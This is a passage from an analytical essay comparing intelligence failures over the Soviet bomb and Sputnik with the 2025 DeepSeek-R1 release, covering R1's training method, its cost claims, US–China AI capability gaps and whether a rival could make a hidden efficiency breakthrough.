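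They had a strong clue that they were underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and no other use required so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The reported 30 tons a month implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

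Analysts recognised that this pointed to two large reactors. But they also calculated, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply them. They trusted this calculation and dismissed the calcium evidence, which should have made them doubt the surveys. Israeli officers reasoned in much the same way in 1973, when they used the Concept to explain away bridging equipment.

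They also assumed that the Soviets would take about as long as the Americans had. In the July 1949 estimate, part of which the National Security Archive has published, they reported signs that the Soviet Union had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, which suggested that a bomb was close. But the United States had built its own plant before it had any plutonium to extract, so they thought the Soviets might have done the same. The American timetable was a poor guide because Soviet scientists had information from spies, a published American account of the wartime project, captured German experts and, as Steury stresses, the certainty that a bomb could work.

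The Americans were much better at detecting the test than at forecasting it. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The detection network had been operating routinely only since that spring, and its 111 earlier alerts had all come from natural causes such as earthquakes. This time scientists traced the dust to an explosion in late August. Truman announced the test on 23 September. This probably astonished Stalin, who had wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it. One CIA office was so cut off from the detection work that it repeated the mid-1953 forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

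### What makes technology different

A new weapon usually becomes dangerous more slowly than a surprise attack such as an air raid, which does most of its damage within hours. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable atomic bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States therefore had time to respond after the first Soviet test, and NSC 68, a government paper from April 1950, proposed a huge increase in military spending. The bomb had political effects sooner, and Burr argues that it made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

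Because development takes years, a government also needs earlier warning of a new technology than of an attack. An hour's notice at Pearl Harbor would have let American gunners man their guns, but a day's notice of Sputnik would only have helped Eisenhower prepare a public response. To launch first, he would have had to choose the faster rocket in 1955, when he already had strategic warning. Scoville later suggested that firmer intelligence might have made policymakers act. Ryan and Keeley doubt it, and they are probably right, since Eisenhower did not believe he was in a race.

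A long development programme leaves traces, such as shipments of calcium, letters from German scientists, activity at a test range or dust in the atmosphere. Attackers leave traces too, but an army can be ready to move for weeks and then go home, whereas a country seldom builds reactors as a bluff. The traces of development are still hard to interpret. Analysts could not tell from signs of a rocket launch whether the payload would be a satellite or a dummy warhead, or from calcium shipments how far the bomb designers had got. To estimate a date from such evidence, analysts need some idea of how a programme normally proceeds, and they tend to base it on their own country's experience.

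A country can cause a technological surprise without planning anything hostile or hiding anything. The Soviet Union had announced its satellite as a contribution to an international research programme. Colonel White's rule of disbelieving Soviet statements would have made sense for someone expecting an invasion, because an attacker has reason to lie about his plans. But Soviet scientists were proud of their satellite and wanted to talk about it, so their public remarks were some of the best evidence available.

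The difference between technological surprise and surprise attack narrows when a country first reveals a weapon in battle. Michael Handel discussed such cases in a 1987 article, *Technological Surprise in War*. The National Academies repeat his example of chaff, strips of metal that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The Germans had tested a similar device but stopped the work because they feared that Britain would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. When the British used chaff against Hamburg in July 1943, the Germans had no defence ready.

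Handel concluded that more than one side will develop any important weapon that is possible, because science works the same way everywhere. A government should therefore assume that its enemy knows as much as it does. This is a good reason not to halt one's own research in the hope that nobody else will think of the idea, but it is too strong as a forecast. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, and Germany never learned during the war that Britain was reading its Enigma ciphers. The missile gap also shows the danger of going further and assuming that an enemy has built everything it knows how to build.

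### Why states reveal secret capabilities

An attacker gives up secrecy when he strikes, but the owner of a new technology can choose whether and when to reveal it. A secret capability cannot impress a rival in peacetime, but a rival who learns of it may find a countermeasure. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have another way of doing the same job and doubt that the rival can counter it. Britain kept its codebreaking secret throughout the Second World War and for decades afterwards because Germany could have changed its ciphers and Britain had no equally good source of intelligence.

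*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen 2024) reviews other views on when states should reveal new capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod thought states should generally save a surprise for wartime, when it is worth most. RAND researchers argued in 1987 that the United States could gain by deliberately showing new capabilities to the Soviets, who already feared American technology. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies American cases of deliberate disclosure, including the F-117 and the B-2 bomber. An article in War on the Rocks adds that such disclosures can lead a rival to waste money on weapons that will not help it. The rival might, for instance, spend heavily on a radar network that cannot detect the newest bombers.

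Jensen and his colleagues built a mathematical model of a crisis between two states to find out when revealing a secret weapon would be rational. They identified three situations:

- A much stronger state reveals the weapon so that its rival will back down without a fight.
- A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival uses the weapon to show the rival that its gamble is riskier than it thinks.
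- A state whose forces have performed badly in another war uses the weapon to restore its reputation. Jensen expects this of Russia after its losses in Ukraine.

The model makes the reasoning explicit, but it depends on the rival noticing the new weapon and interpreting it as intended. Its examples are mainly imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it has not yet been tested much against history.

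The Soviet cases fit Green and Long's argument fairly well. Stalin kept quiet about the bomb in 1949 because the Soviet Union had few and could not easily have replaced them, and because he feared that publicity would push the Americans to speed up their own programme. In August 1957 the Soviets announced their first successful test of an intercontinental missile within days. They lost little by announcing it, since no country could shoot such a missile down. The CIA could neither confirm nor deny the claim when Congress asked. Sputnik then provided the proof, since anyone with a suitable radio could hear it.

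Disclosure can also help a rival copy the technology. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, is about this risk. The atomic bomb is the clearest example. When the United States used it in 1945, every other government learned that the weapon worked, and Soviet scientists no longer had to fear that they were spending years on something impossible.

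Khrushchev's boasts also failed to make the Americans more cautious. In Jensen's model, a state that sees a rival's new capability raises its estimate of the rival's strength and acts more cautiously. The Americans did raise their estimate after Sputnik, but they responded by building missiles faster. By 1961 they had a large lead and knew from satellites that Khrushchev was bluffing.

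## Does the release of DeepSeek-R1 fit the pattern?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI developers rely on, lost about $589 billion in market value. Investors had just noticed R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier and seemed to have built very cheaply. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison fits in at least one respect, because specialists had followed DeepSeek's progress through its publications, while senior officials in Washington said they were surprised.

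### From the first coding model to the market panic

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. According to *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025), the company started with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from a purchase in 2021, the year before the United States restricted their export.

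DeepSeek released its first coding model in November 2023. In 2024 it released V2, in which it tested two designs for making models cheaper to train and run, and in November it previewed R1. V3, a general-purpose model, followed at the end of December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, and that its final training had cost $5.576 million. It also disclosed that DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

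R1 came out on 20 January 2025, with open weights. Goodrich recalls that Western news media took nearly a week to notice. On Sunday 26 January DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT in daily downloads and reached the top of Apple's app store, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*. Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent the next day. In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts puts the one-day loss for all American technology shares at $1 trillion.

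By then the cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. The newsletter of CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, had already covered V3. DeepSeek published no new technical results over that weekend, so the most likely cause of the fall is that many more people suddenly started paying attention.

### How R1 learned to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it use more computation on a hard question. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced this approach to the public with its o1 model in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek developed its own method and published it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

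The company first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. It took the base version of V3 and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, and then scored it against the other attempts at the same problem:

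score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while limiting the size of each update. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training by reward instead of by example is called reinforcement learning.

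R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek had given the model no worked solutions to imitate. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches, presumably because attempts that did so were more often right.

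R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company added thousands of readable examples, a reward for staying in one language, and further training on writing and general questions. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the company kept it because people preferred the result.

The method requires a strong base model and problems with checkable answers, and several laboratories had both. They also knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length would improve its performance, much as Soviet physicists knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb would work. Amy Zegart, who studied the missed chances before September 11, made a similar point in a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), noting that DeepSeek had reproduced the performance of OpenAI's best model without access to OpenAI's work but had known that such a model existed.

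### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure of about $5.6 million is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The company counted 2.788 million hours of use on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours, using 2,048 chips for less than two months. DeepSeek stated plainly that the total left out earlier research and experiments.

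Pajot (2025) points out in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French institute Ifri, that the total also left out salaries and data centres, although he treats the figure as R1's. Wider definitions of cost give much larger numbers. Goodrich mentions outside estimates of about $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included. CSET thought the company had probably spent closer to $1 billion on chips and research. Pajot gives $1.6 billion, assuming that DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips, as the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed. The larger estimates are a better guide to what it takes to become a company that can build such a model, since the $5.6 million is only what it would cost to repeat the last step.

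DeepSeek could have understated its hours, but the number is plausible. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that it has 671 billion parameters divided among many sub-networks and uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed in training is six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

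More detailed formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give an estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million chip hours, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that V3 is consistent with the earlier scaling laws, which relate a model's size, training data and compute to its performance. But the formulas predict a model's cost but not its quality, so they do not show whether anyone should have expected such a good model at that cost.

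V3 was cheap to train by the standards of the time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performed no better but took 30.84 million hours on superior H100 chips, eleven times as many hours as V3. Llama also runs all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, eleven times as many as V3 does, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could by itself account for most of the saving. DeepSeek had refined that technique, but other researchers had been using it for years.

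Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued that V3 fitted an existing trend. According to CSET, he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that costs had been falling quickly across the industry. Amodei was defending his company's position against a competitor, but his claim is consistent with the scaling calculation.

### Who knew?

Zegart said DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of the Stanford faculty who work on AI, because they had followed the company for a couple of years. Her host, the China specialist Elizabeth Economy, remembered a meeting in California where she and other China specialists were surprised by DeepSeek but the people from AI companies were not.

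The evidence was easy to find. Chinese media had been publishing admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, and SemiAnalysis had written about the company several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, said on *The Ezra Klein Show* in 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released its first coding model.

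Yet senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Their surprise is consistent with Buchanan's account, because an official can watch a company for a year and still misjudge what it will do next. Buchanan had also worked on the policy that DeepSeek seemed to have defeated, so he had a reason to present the company as already well understood.

Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, gave the most useful account of what the government expected. The Washington Times (2025) reports that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. By Mulligan's count, DeepSeek caught up five months later. She said OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory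 to catch up to be Chinese.

If Mulligan remembers correctly, the officials had an accurate forecast of when a competitor would match o1 but no warning about which competitor it would be. This fits with Goodrich's report that American companies believed they had a two-year lead over China. A lead of a few months over other American companies and two years over Chinese ones would have seemed consistent. Mulligan's account conflicts with Economy's memory that people from the industry were not surprised. Engineers who read DeepSeek's papers may have known how good it was, while executives still assumed that an American company would be the next to match o1. Mulligan was also trying to interest the government in her company's work, which a Chinese threat would make easier.

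The presidential transition probably made things worse. R1 came out on inauguration day, so Biden's officials were leaving when they might have reported on it, and Trump's had been in office for only a week when the market fell. On 28 January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications. She added that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" and let China develop the program. Officials who blame their predecessors have little reason to mention any warning they inherited.

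The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn them. That may be right, and Zegart's remark about the CIA supports it, but the officials' surprise is weak evidence by itself. Officials can claim to be surprised after ignoring a warning, as several did after earlier disasters, and the agencies' reports on DeepSeek remain secret.

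Pajot suspects that some of the surprise in the United States was "feigned" and compares it with the reaction in 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei launched a phone with an unexpectedly advanced chip. American technology companies could use the alarm to argue for less regulation or more support. This may explain some executives' statements, but it does not explain why shareholders sold, losing hundreds of billions of dollars.

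### Was Beijing surprised too?

Zegart thinks leaders in Beijing, like those in Washington, believed the United States was far ahead. Goodrich calls DeepSeek an outlier with no strong ties to the government, and an example of how innovation in China can come from where the state least expects it. Pajot suggests its success may have pleasantly surprised the authorities.

On 20 January, before R1 was famous, Liang attended a meeting of China's State Council and met Premier Li Qiang. Someone senior already thought he was worth inviting, which is evidence that R1 did not take the Chinese government completely by surprise. But the government may have recognised a promising company without expecting it to match OpenAI, and no published Chinese document establishes what it expected.

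If Beijing did not expect R1, a spy in a Chinese ministry could not have warned Washington about it. David Kahn wanted that kind of source in Tokyo before Pearl Harbor, but the plans for R1 belonged to a company with about 140 employees that published its methods. Langan Riekhof and Lin list China as the perpetrator of the DeepSeek surprise, alongside Japan in 1941 and Hamas in 2023. The Chinese government did not plan the release and perhaps did not expect it, so it was a perpetrator only in a loose sense.

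### DeepSeek beside the older cases

The table compares R1 with the three classic cases on six features that recur in explanations of surprise.

| | Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Sputnik, 1957 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Heavy: more decrypts on ship movements concerned the Philippines than Hawaii | Moderate: large deployments and exercises had become routine | Light on the plan, heavier on the date | Moderate: many Chinese companies were releasing models |
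| Preconception | Japan would strike elsewhere, and torpedoes would not work in the harbour | The Concept: no war until Egypt had the aircraft | Coming second would matter little | China was two years behind and needed the best chips |
| Deception | Radio silence and changed call signs | A cover story of weakness and an exercise | None needed, since Moscow announced its plans | None known about the model; possibly some about chips |
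| Scattered knowledge | Secrecy kept decrypts from the commanders | One agency judged the evidence, and its chief kept the listening devices mostly off | One officer may have blocked reports of the date; most of Congress knew little | Researchers knew, but few officials asked them |
| Imagination | Officers had thought of a raid but dismissed it | Analysts did not grasp Sadat's limited aims | Officials foresaw the satellite but not the alarm | Few officials expected a Chinese company to be first to match o1 |
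| Policy response | War | Late mobilisation and war | ARPA, NASA, money for science teaching, more missiles | Calls for tighter chip controls, but no new institution on that scale |

DeepSeek-R1 most closely fits the pattern of preconception, and it resembles the 1973 case more than the popular comparison with Sputnik suggests. Israeli analysts kept watching for aircraft deliveries after Sadat had chosen a smaller war that did not require them. American officials similarly assumed that building a leading model required access to the best chips, but DeepSeek found methods that needed fewer of them. In both cases, people relied on an indicator that had been useful before the rival's needs changed.

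The parallel is only partial, because DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. Roberts notes that it trained its models on H800s acquired before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had at least 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips, half of them H100s, which it could not have bought legally. If so, DeepSeek did conceal something important, and Americans who thought the export controls had kept such chips from it were wrong for a reason unrelated to clever software.

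Noise explains less of the surprise, because DeepSeek's publications made it one of the easiest Chinese developers to pick out, even in a crowded field. The Cipher Brief concedes that finding one company in China's technology industry could be like finding a needle in a haystack, and Roberts describes a "hundred model war" among Chinese developers. But analysts only had to read DeepSeek's technical papers and judge whether their claims were true, without decrypting anything or guessing at a hidden purpose.

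Knowledge of DeepSeek's work was also scattered, even though its papers, unlike the decrypts of 1941, were public. The people who understood them worked in universities and companies and seldom met the government officials responsible for China policy. The Cipher Brief adds that American intelligence officers need burdensome approvals to contact people in American industry, because their agencies treat such contacts as intelligence collection.

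### The rival verdicts

Langan Riekhof and Lin give the strongest verdict. They call R1 a strategic shock to the American policy community, though not to most AI researchers, because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. They offer two explanations: officials seldom talked to the researchers who had a more accurate picture, and China specialists failed to imagine that engineers without the best chips might tailor their software to the chips they had.

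Zegart and Economy provide good support for the first explanation. The second is harder to accept as stated. DeepSeek had published its main designs with V2 in 2024, and Roberts points out that Western companies already knew many of its techniques and had experimented with them. Mike Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought the outcome quite natural, since "engineers are going to engineer" when a government restricts what they can buy. People in the field were familiar with the possibility, but no institution asked its analysts to examine it. The same failure occurred with NORAD and hijacked aircraft before September 11.

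Langan Riekhof and Lin also write that outsiders were wrong to assume that more advanced hardware is always the answer. Their objection to "always" is fair, but DeepSeek's chief executive would have agreed with much of the assumption. He said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The Cipher Brief argues that the agencies neglected economic and technological intelligence and still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats, although a company's progress in AI can now matter as much as a new weapon. This is a reasonable explanation for why nobody senior had a report on DeepSeek at hand. However, some of the signs it says analysts could have noticed are weak evidence, such as the company's large office and the computing subsidies in Hangzhou, where it is based. Many companies had large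 offices, and the subsidies were open to others. Such details look significant only to someone who already knows which company succeeded, which is the error Wohlstetter warned historians about. The published papers and the R1 preview were much better evidence, and understanding them took expertise more than intelligence collection.

Charles Ferguson disagrees in a commentary for Project Syndicate. He writes that a Chinese model on a par with American ones "should come as no surprise" because it was the predictable result of Western policy failure, for which the AI industry bears much of the blame. He is right that someone could have predicted that China would eventually build a strong model. But his claim would be more convincing if somebody had predicted it, and the closest thing to a recorded forecast is OpenAI's estimate of its own lead, which did not mention China. Ferguson also wanted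 a mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and R1 was a convenient argument for it. The congressional commission on China had recommended something similar in 2024, before R1 existed.

Roberts, Pajot and Sebastien Laye reject the comparison with Sputnik. Laye argues in The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment* that DeepSeek replicated existing models at lower cost, whereas in 1957 the United States was fundamentally behind. Pajot considers R1 not comparable to the first satellite because it optimised existing technology. Roberts defines a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, and finds little sign that China had done so.

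They are right about R1, but Laye is wrong about Sputnik, because the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The two episodes are most alike in the exaggerated reaction to them, and Roberts himself compares the alarm over DeepSeek with the panic of 1957.

DeepSeek's admirers made an error much like belief in the missile gap. They judged the company's total computing power from one cheap training run, much as others had judged the Soviet arsenal from one launch. Goodrich reports that DeepSeek had to stop accepting new accounts soon after R1's release. The company blamed cyberattacks, but he thinks it more likely lacked the chips to meet demand. Yet in the same interview he suggested that China and the United States might already be level, particularly in algorithms, which is too broad a claim to rest on one model.

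Unlike the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite, DeepSeek was the second to build a leading reasoning model. Pajot observes that an open model by American researchers, which matched OpenAI's and DeepSeek's for less than $50, attracted almost no attention. He concludes that Americans were alarmed by DeepSeek's nationality. His comparison is loose, because the $50 paid only for adapting a model someone else had trained. But Mulligan's account supports his conclusion, since OpenAI had expected a competitor to catch up at about that time, and the shock was that it was Chinese.

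### Did R1 change the trend or only beliefs about it?

Later events give little evidence that R1 changed the direction of AI development. Within about a month Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their loss, and the largest American developers had not cut their plans for new data centres. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued that cheaper AI would increase total demand for computing, because people use more of something when its price falls. Investors came to agree. American companies could also use DeepSeek's published methods with more chips.

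The official response to R1 was small compared with the response to Sputnik. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren asked the commerce secretary to strengthen the chip controls, and several countries moved to ban or restrict DeepSeek's app. Two other American initiatives were not responses to the market's fall. The $500 billion Stargate plan for American data centres, which Trump announced on 21 January, had been in preparation since 2024, and he ordered a national AI plan four days before the market fell. Congress funded science teaching after Sputnik, but in February 2025 the National Science Foundation, a main funder of American research, dismissed 168 employees.

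A surprise can be major even if the response to it is modest. The test is whether leaving policy unchanged would have done serious harm, and the case that R1 meets it is weak. R1 overturned an assumption about how far China was behind, but it did not give China a lead. Zegart's term "near miss" describes it better. She meant that the government had failed to notice a rival's progress in a technology where such progress might one day give the rival an advantage from which the United States could not recover. The government did fail in this way, although R1 itself did little damage.

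Later accusations of copying complicate the idea that R1 proved Chinese independence. Through a practice called distillation, developers can train one model on another's answers and so transfer some of the other model's abilities at low cost. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing allegations that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts.

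Anthropic's accusation came a year after R1's release and does not show how DeepSeek trained that model. R1-Zero improved by training on problems whose answers a computer could check, so distillation is not needed to explain its progress. But DeepSeek has never released its training data, and V3's base model could have learned from American models' answers before the reinforcement learning began. Pajot adds that distillation had so far let developers reproduce existing models cheaply but not build much better ones. If DeepSeek did rely on distillation, R1 is good evidence that a rival can catch up quickly but poor evidence that it can pull ahead.

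Zegart's study of DeepSeek's staff is some of the best evidence that the company's ability was its own. Her research assistant gathered information on 201 of the 223 people who contributed to DeepSeek's five papers. More than half had never trained outside China, and most of the 49 who had spent time in the United States had stayed for only a year. The papers had always listed their contributors, so analysts could have done the same work before January 2025 and learned that China could train such people at home.

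R1 had a more lasting effect through its distribution. Anyone could download and adapt it for free, and major Chinese platforms, including WeChat and Baidu, soon built it into their services. Zegart argued that the real race was to get the world to adopt one's models, and that American companies were too busy trying to invent the next one first. Roberts had said that a true Sputnik moment could come about through wider practical use of AI in China or through a Chinese advance in a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. He thought that if China won through adoption, Americans would realise it slowly, because there would be no single launch to alarm them.

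In Langan Riekhof and Lin's terms for technological surprises, this makes R1 a surprise of timing and diffusion more than of emergence. Diffusion has also limited what Washington can do about DeepSeek. An interagency committee recommended putting the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, over accusations that it had helped China's military and intelligence services. According to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, which draws on Reuters' reporting from 2026, the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump's visit to China. By then many American companies were using DeepSeek's models because they cost much less than American ones, and those companies would probably have objected to the listing too.

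## Could a rival make an AI breakthrough without being seen?

Chinese AI models trail American ones by several months on most public measures. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one Capabilities Index, finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Over that period, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

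The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have recently come closer to closed models. Since January 2026 they have trailed them by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That figure is only a rough measure, because the average gap was 8 index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind American models. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, then looked up when American models had reached the same ability as V4. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more reliable because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some with unpublished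 questions.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. A small percentage can hide a large lag, because strong models all score close to full marks on easier tests. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97 per cent on competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

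The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The model trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI says its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

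The gap may now be growing. By late November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, and the best public American model scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy. The nine-month figure is a journalist's projection, and the index had just changed its methods, which slightly hurt Chinese models.

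Close monitoring of released models has not prevented surprises. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 amazed developers and alarmed Washington, only 18 months after DeepSeek-R1 had done the same. But K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks published by its own developer, Moonshot, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

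### Strong models kept for internal use

All these measures cover only released models, and a developer's best system may be months ahead of those. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI had used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI says some of the unchecked results could contain errors. Even so, it had a model for weeks that no outsider could test. That model could probably do work that OpenAI's public models could not, because otherwise the company would have had little reason to keep crediting it.

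Outsiders knew about the model only because OpenAI told them. Even when outsiders know that a system exists, they may not be able to rank it. Epoch AI's data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system, dated May 2026, that is marked as unreleased and has no score.

For now, the American lead probably looks smaller than it is because outsiders can't see unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the measured lead, based on its author's personal estimate.

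The correction holds only while Chinese companies keep releasing models quickly. If one of them stopped, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had fallen behind or pulled ahead. Tom's Hardware repeats a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. A company hiding a strong model might look much the same, at least for a few months. The main difference would be that it still used large amounts of computing power.

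### A more efficient training method

A rival with few chips could try to compensate with better methods, as DeepSeek partly did. More recent Chinese models have raised the same possibility. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones as its developer being very good. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, say that such training is not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

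A short calculation shows how large a breakthrough in efficiency would have to be. Suppose a rival has one tenth of the leader's compute. To train an equally good model, it must get ten times as much capability from each unit of compute. If its methods become *r* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years they are *r*ᵗ times as efficient, so it needs

*r*ᵗ = 10, which gives *t* = log 10 ÷ log *r*

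At a rate of 3x a year, the rival needs about 2.1 years of secret progress, and at 6x a year it needs about 1.3 years. The table also covers slower and faster rates, and a rival with one sixteenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to make up a tenfold gap | Years to make up a sixteenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 1.5 |
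| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Nobody knows with much confidence how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. Researchers estimate the rate by comparing how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same performance, and the result depends on the test they choose. The rate also varies with scale, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. The compute figures are often guesses, because leading companies seldom publish them. Epoch AI, for example, labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

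The calculation also assumes that the leader makes no progress. If both sides improve their methods at the same rate, the rival never closes the gap this way. If the rival improves sixfold a year and the leader threefold, the rival gains only a factor of two each year and needs 3.3 years, even if the leader buys no more chips. The 2.1 years is therefore better read as the size of the breakthrough than as a waiting time. The rival would have to find methods today that the leader would reach in about two years.

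A rival could make a breakthrough unseen through a single large discovery, but probably not through steady progress in secret. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so ChinaTalk, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better methods faster. It adds that Chinese developers have made some very important advances in efficiency, but that American advances far outnumber them.

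Actual models seem to contradict this. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used about one sixteenth of GPT-5's training compute. At the table's middle rates, a gain of that size should take between one and a half and two and a half years. Part of the discrepancy may be due to an overestimate of GPT-5's compute, but DeepSeek was also building on work that others had already done.

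ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Followers can use methods already shown to work, buy training material more cheaply a few months late, and train on the leader's outputs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that copying from American models cuts this lead by about half. The 13 months is shorter than the table's figures, probably because it measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level, when the leader also had fewer chips. Drafting cannot put a rival ahead, because it depends on having a leader to follow.

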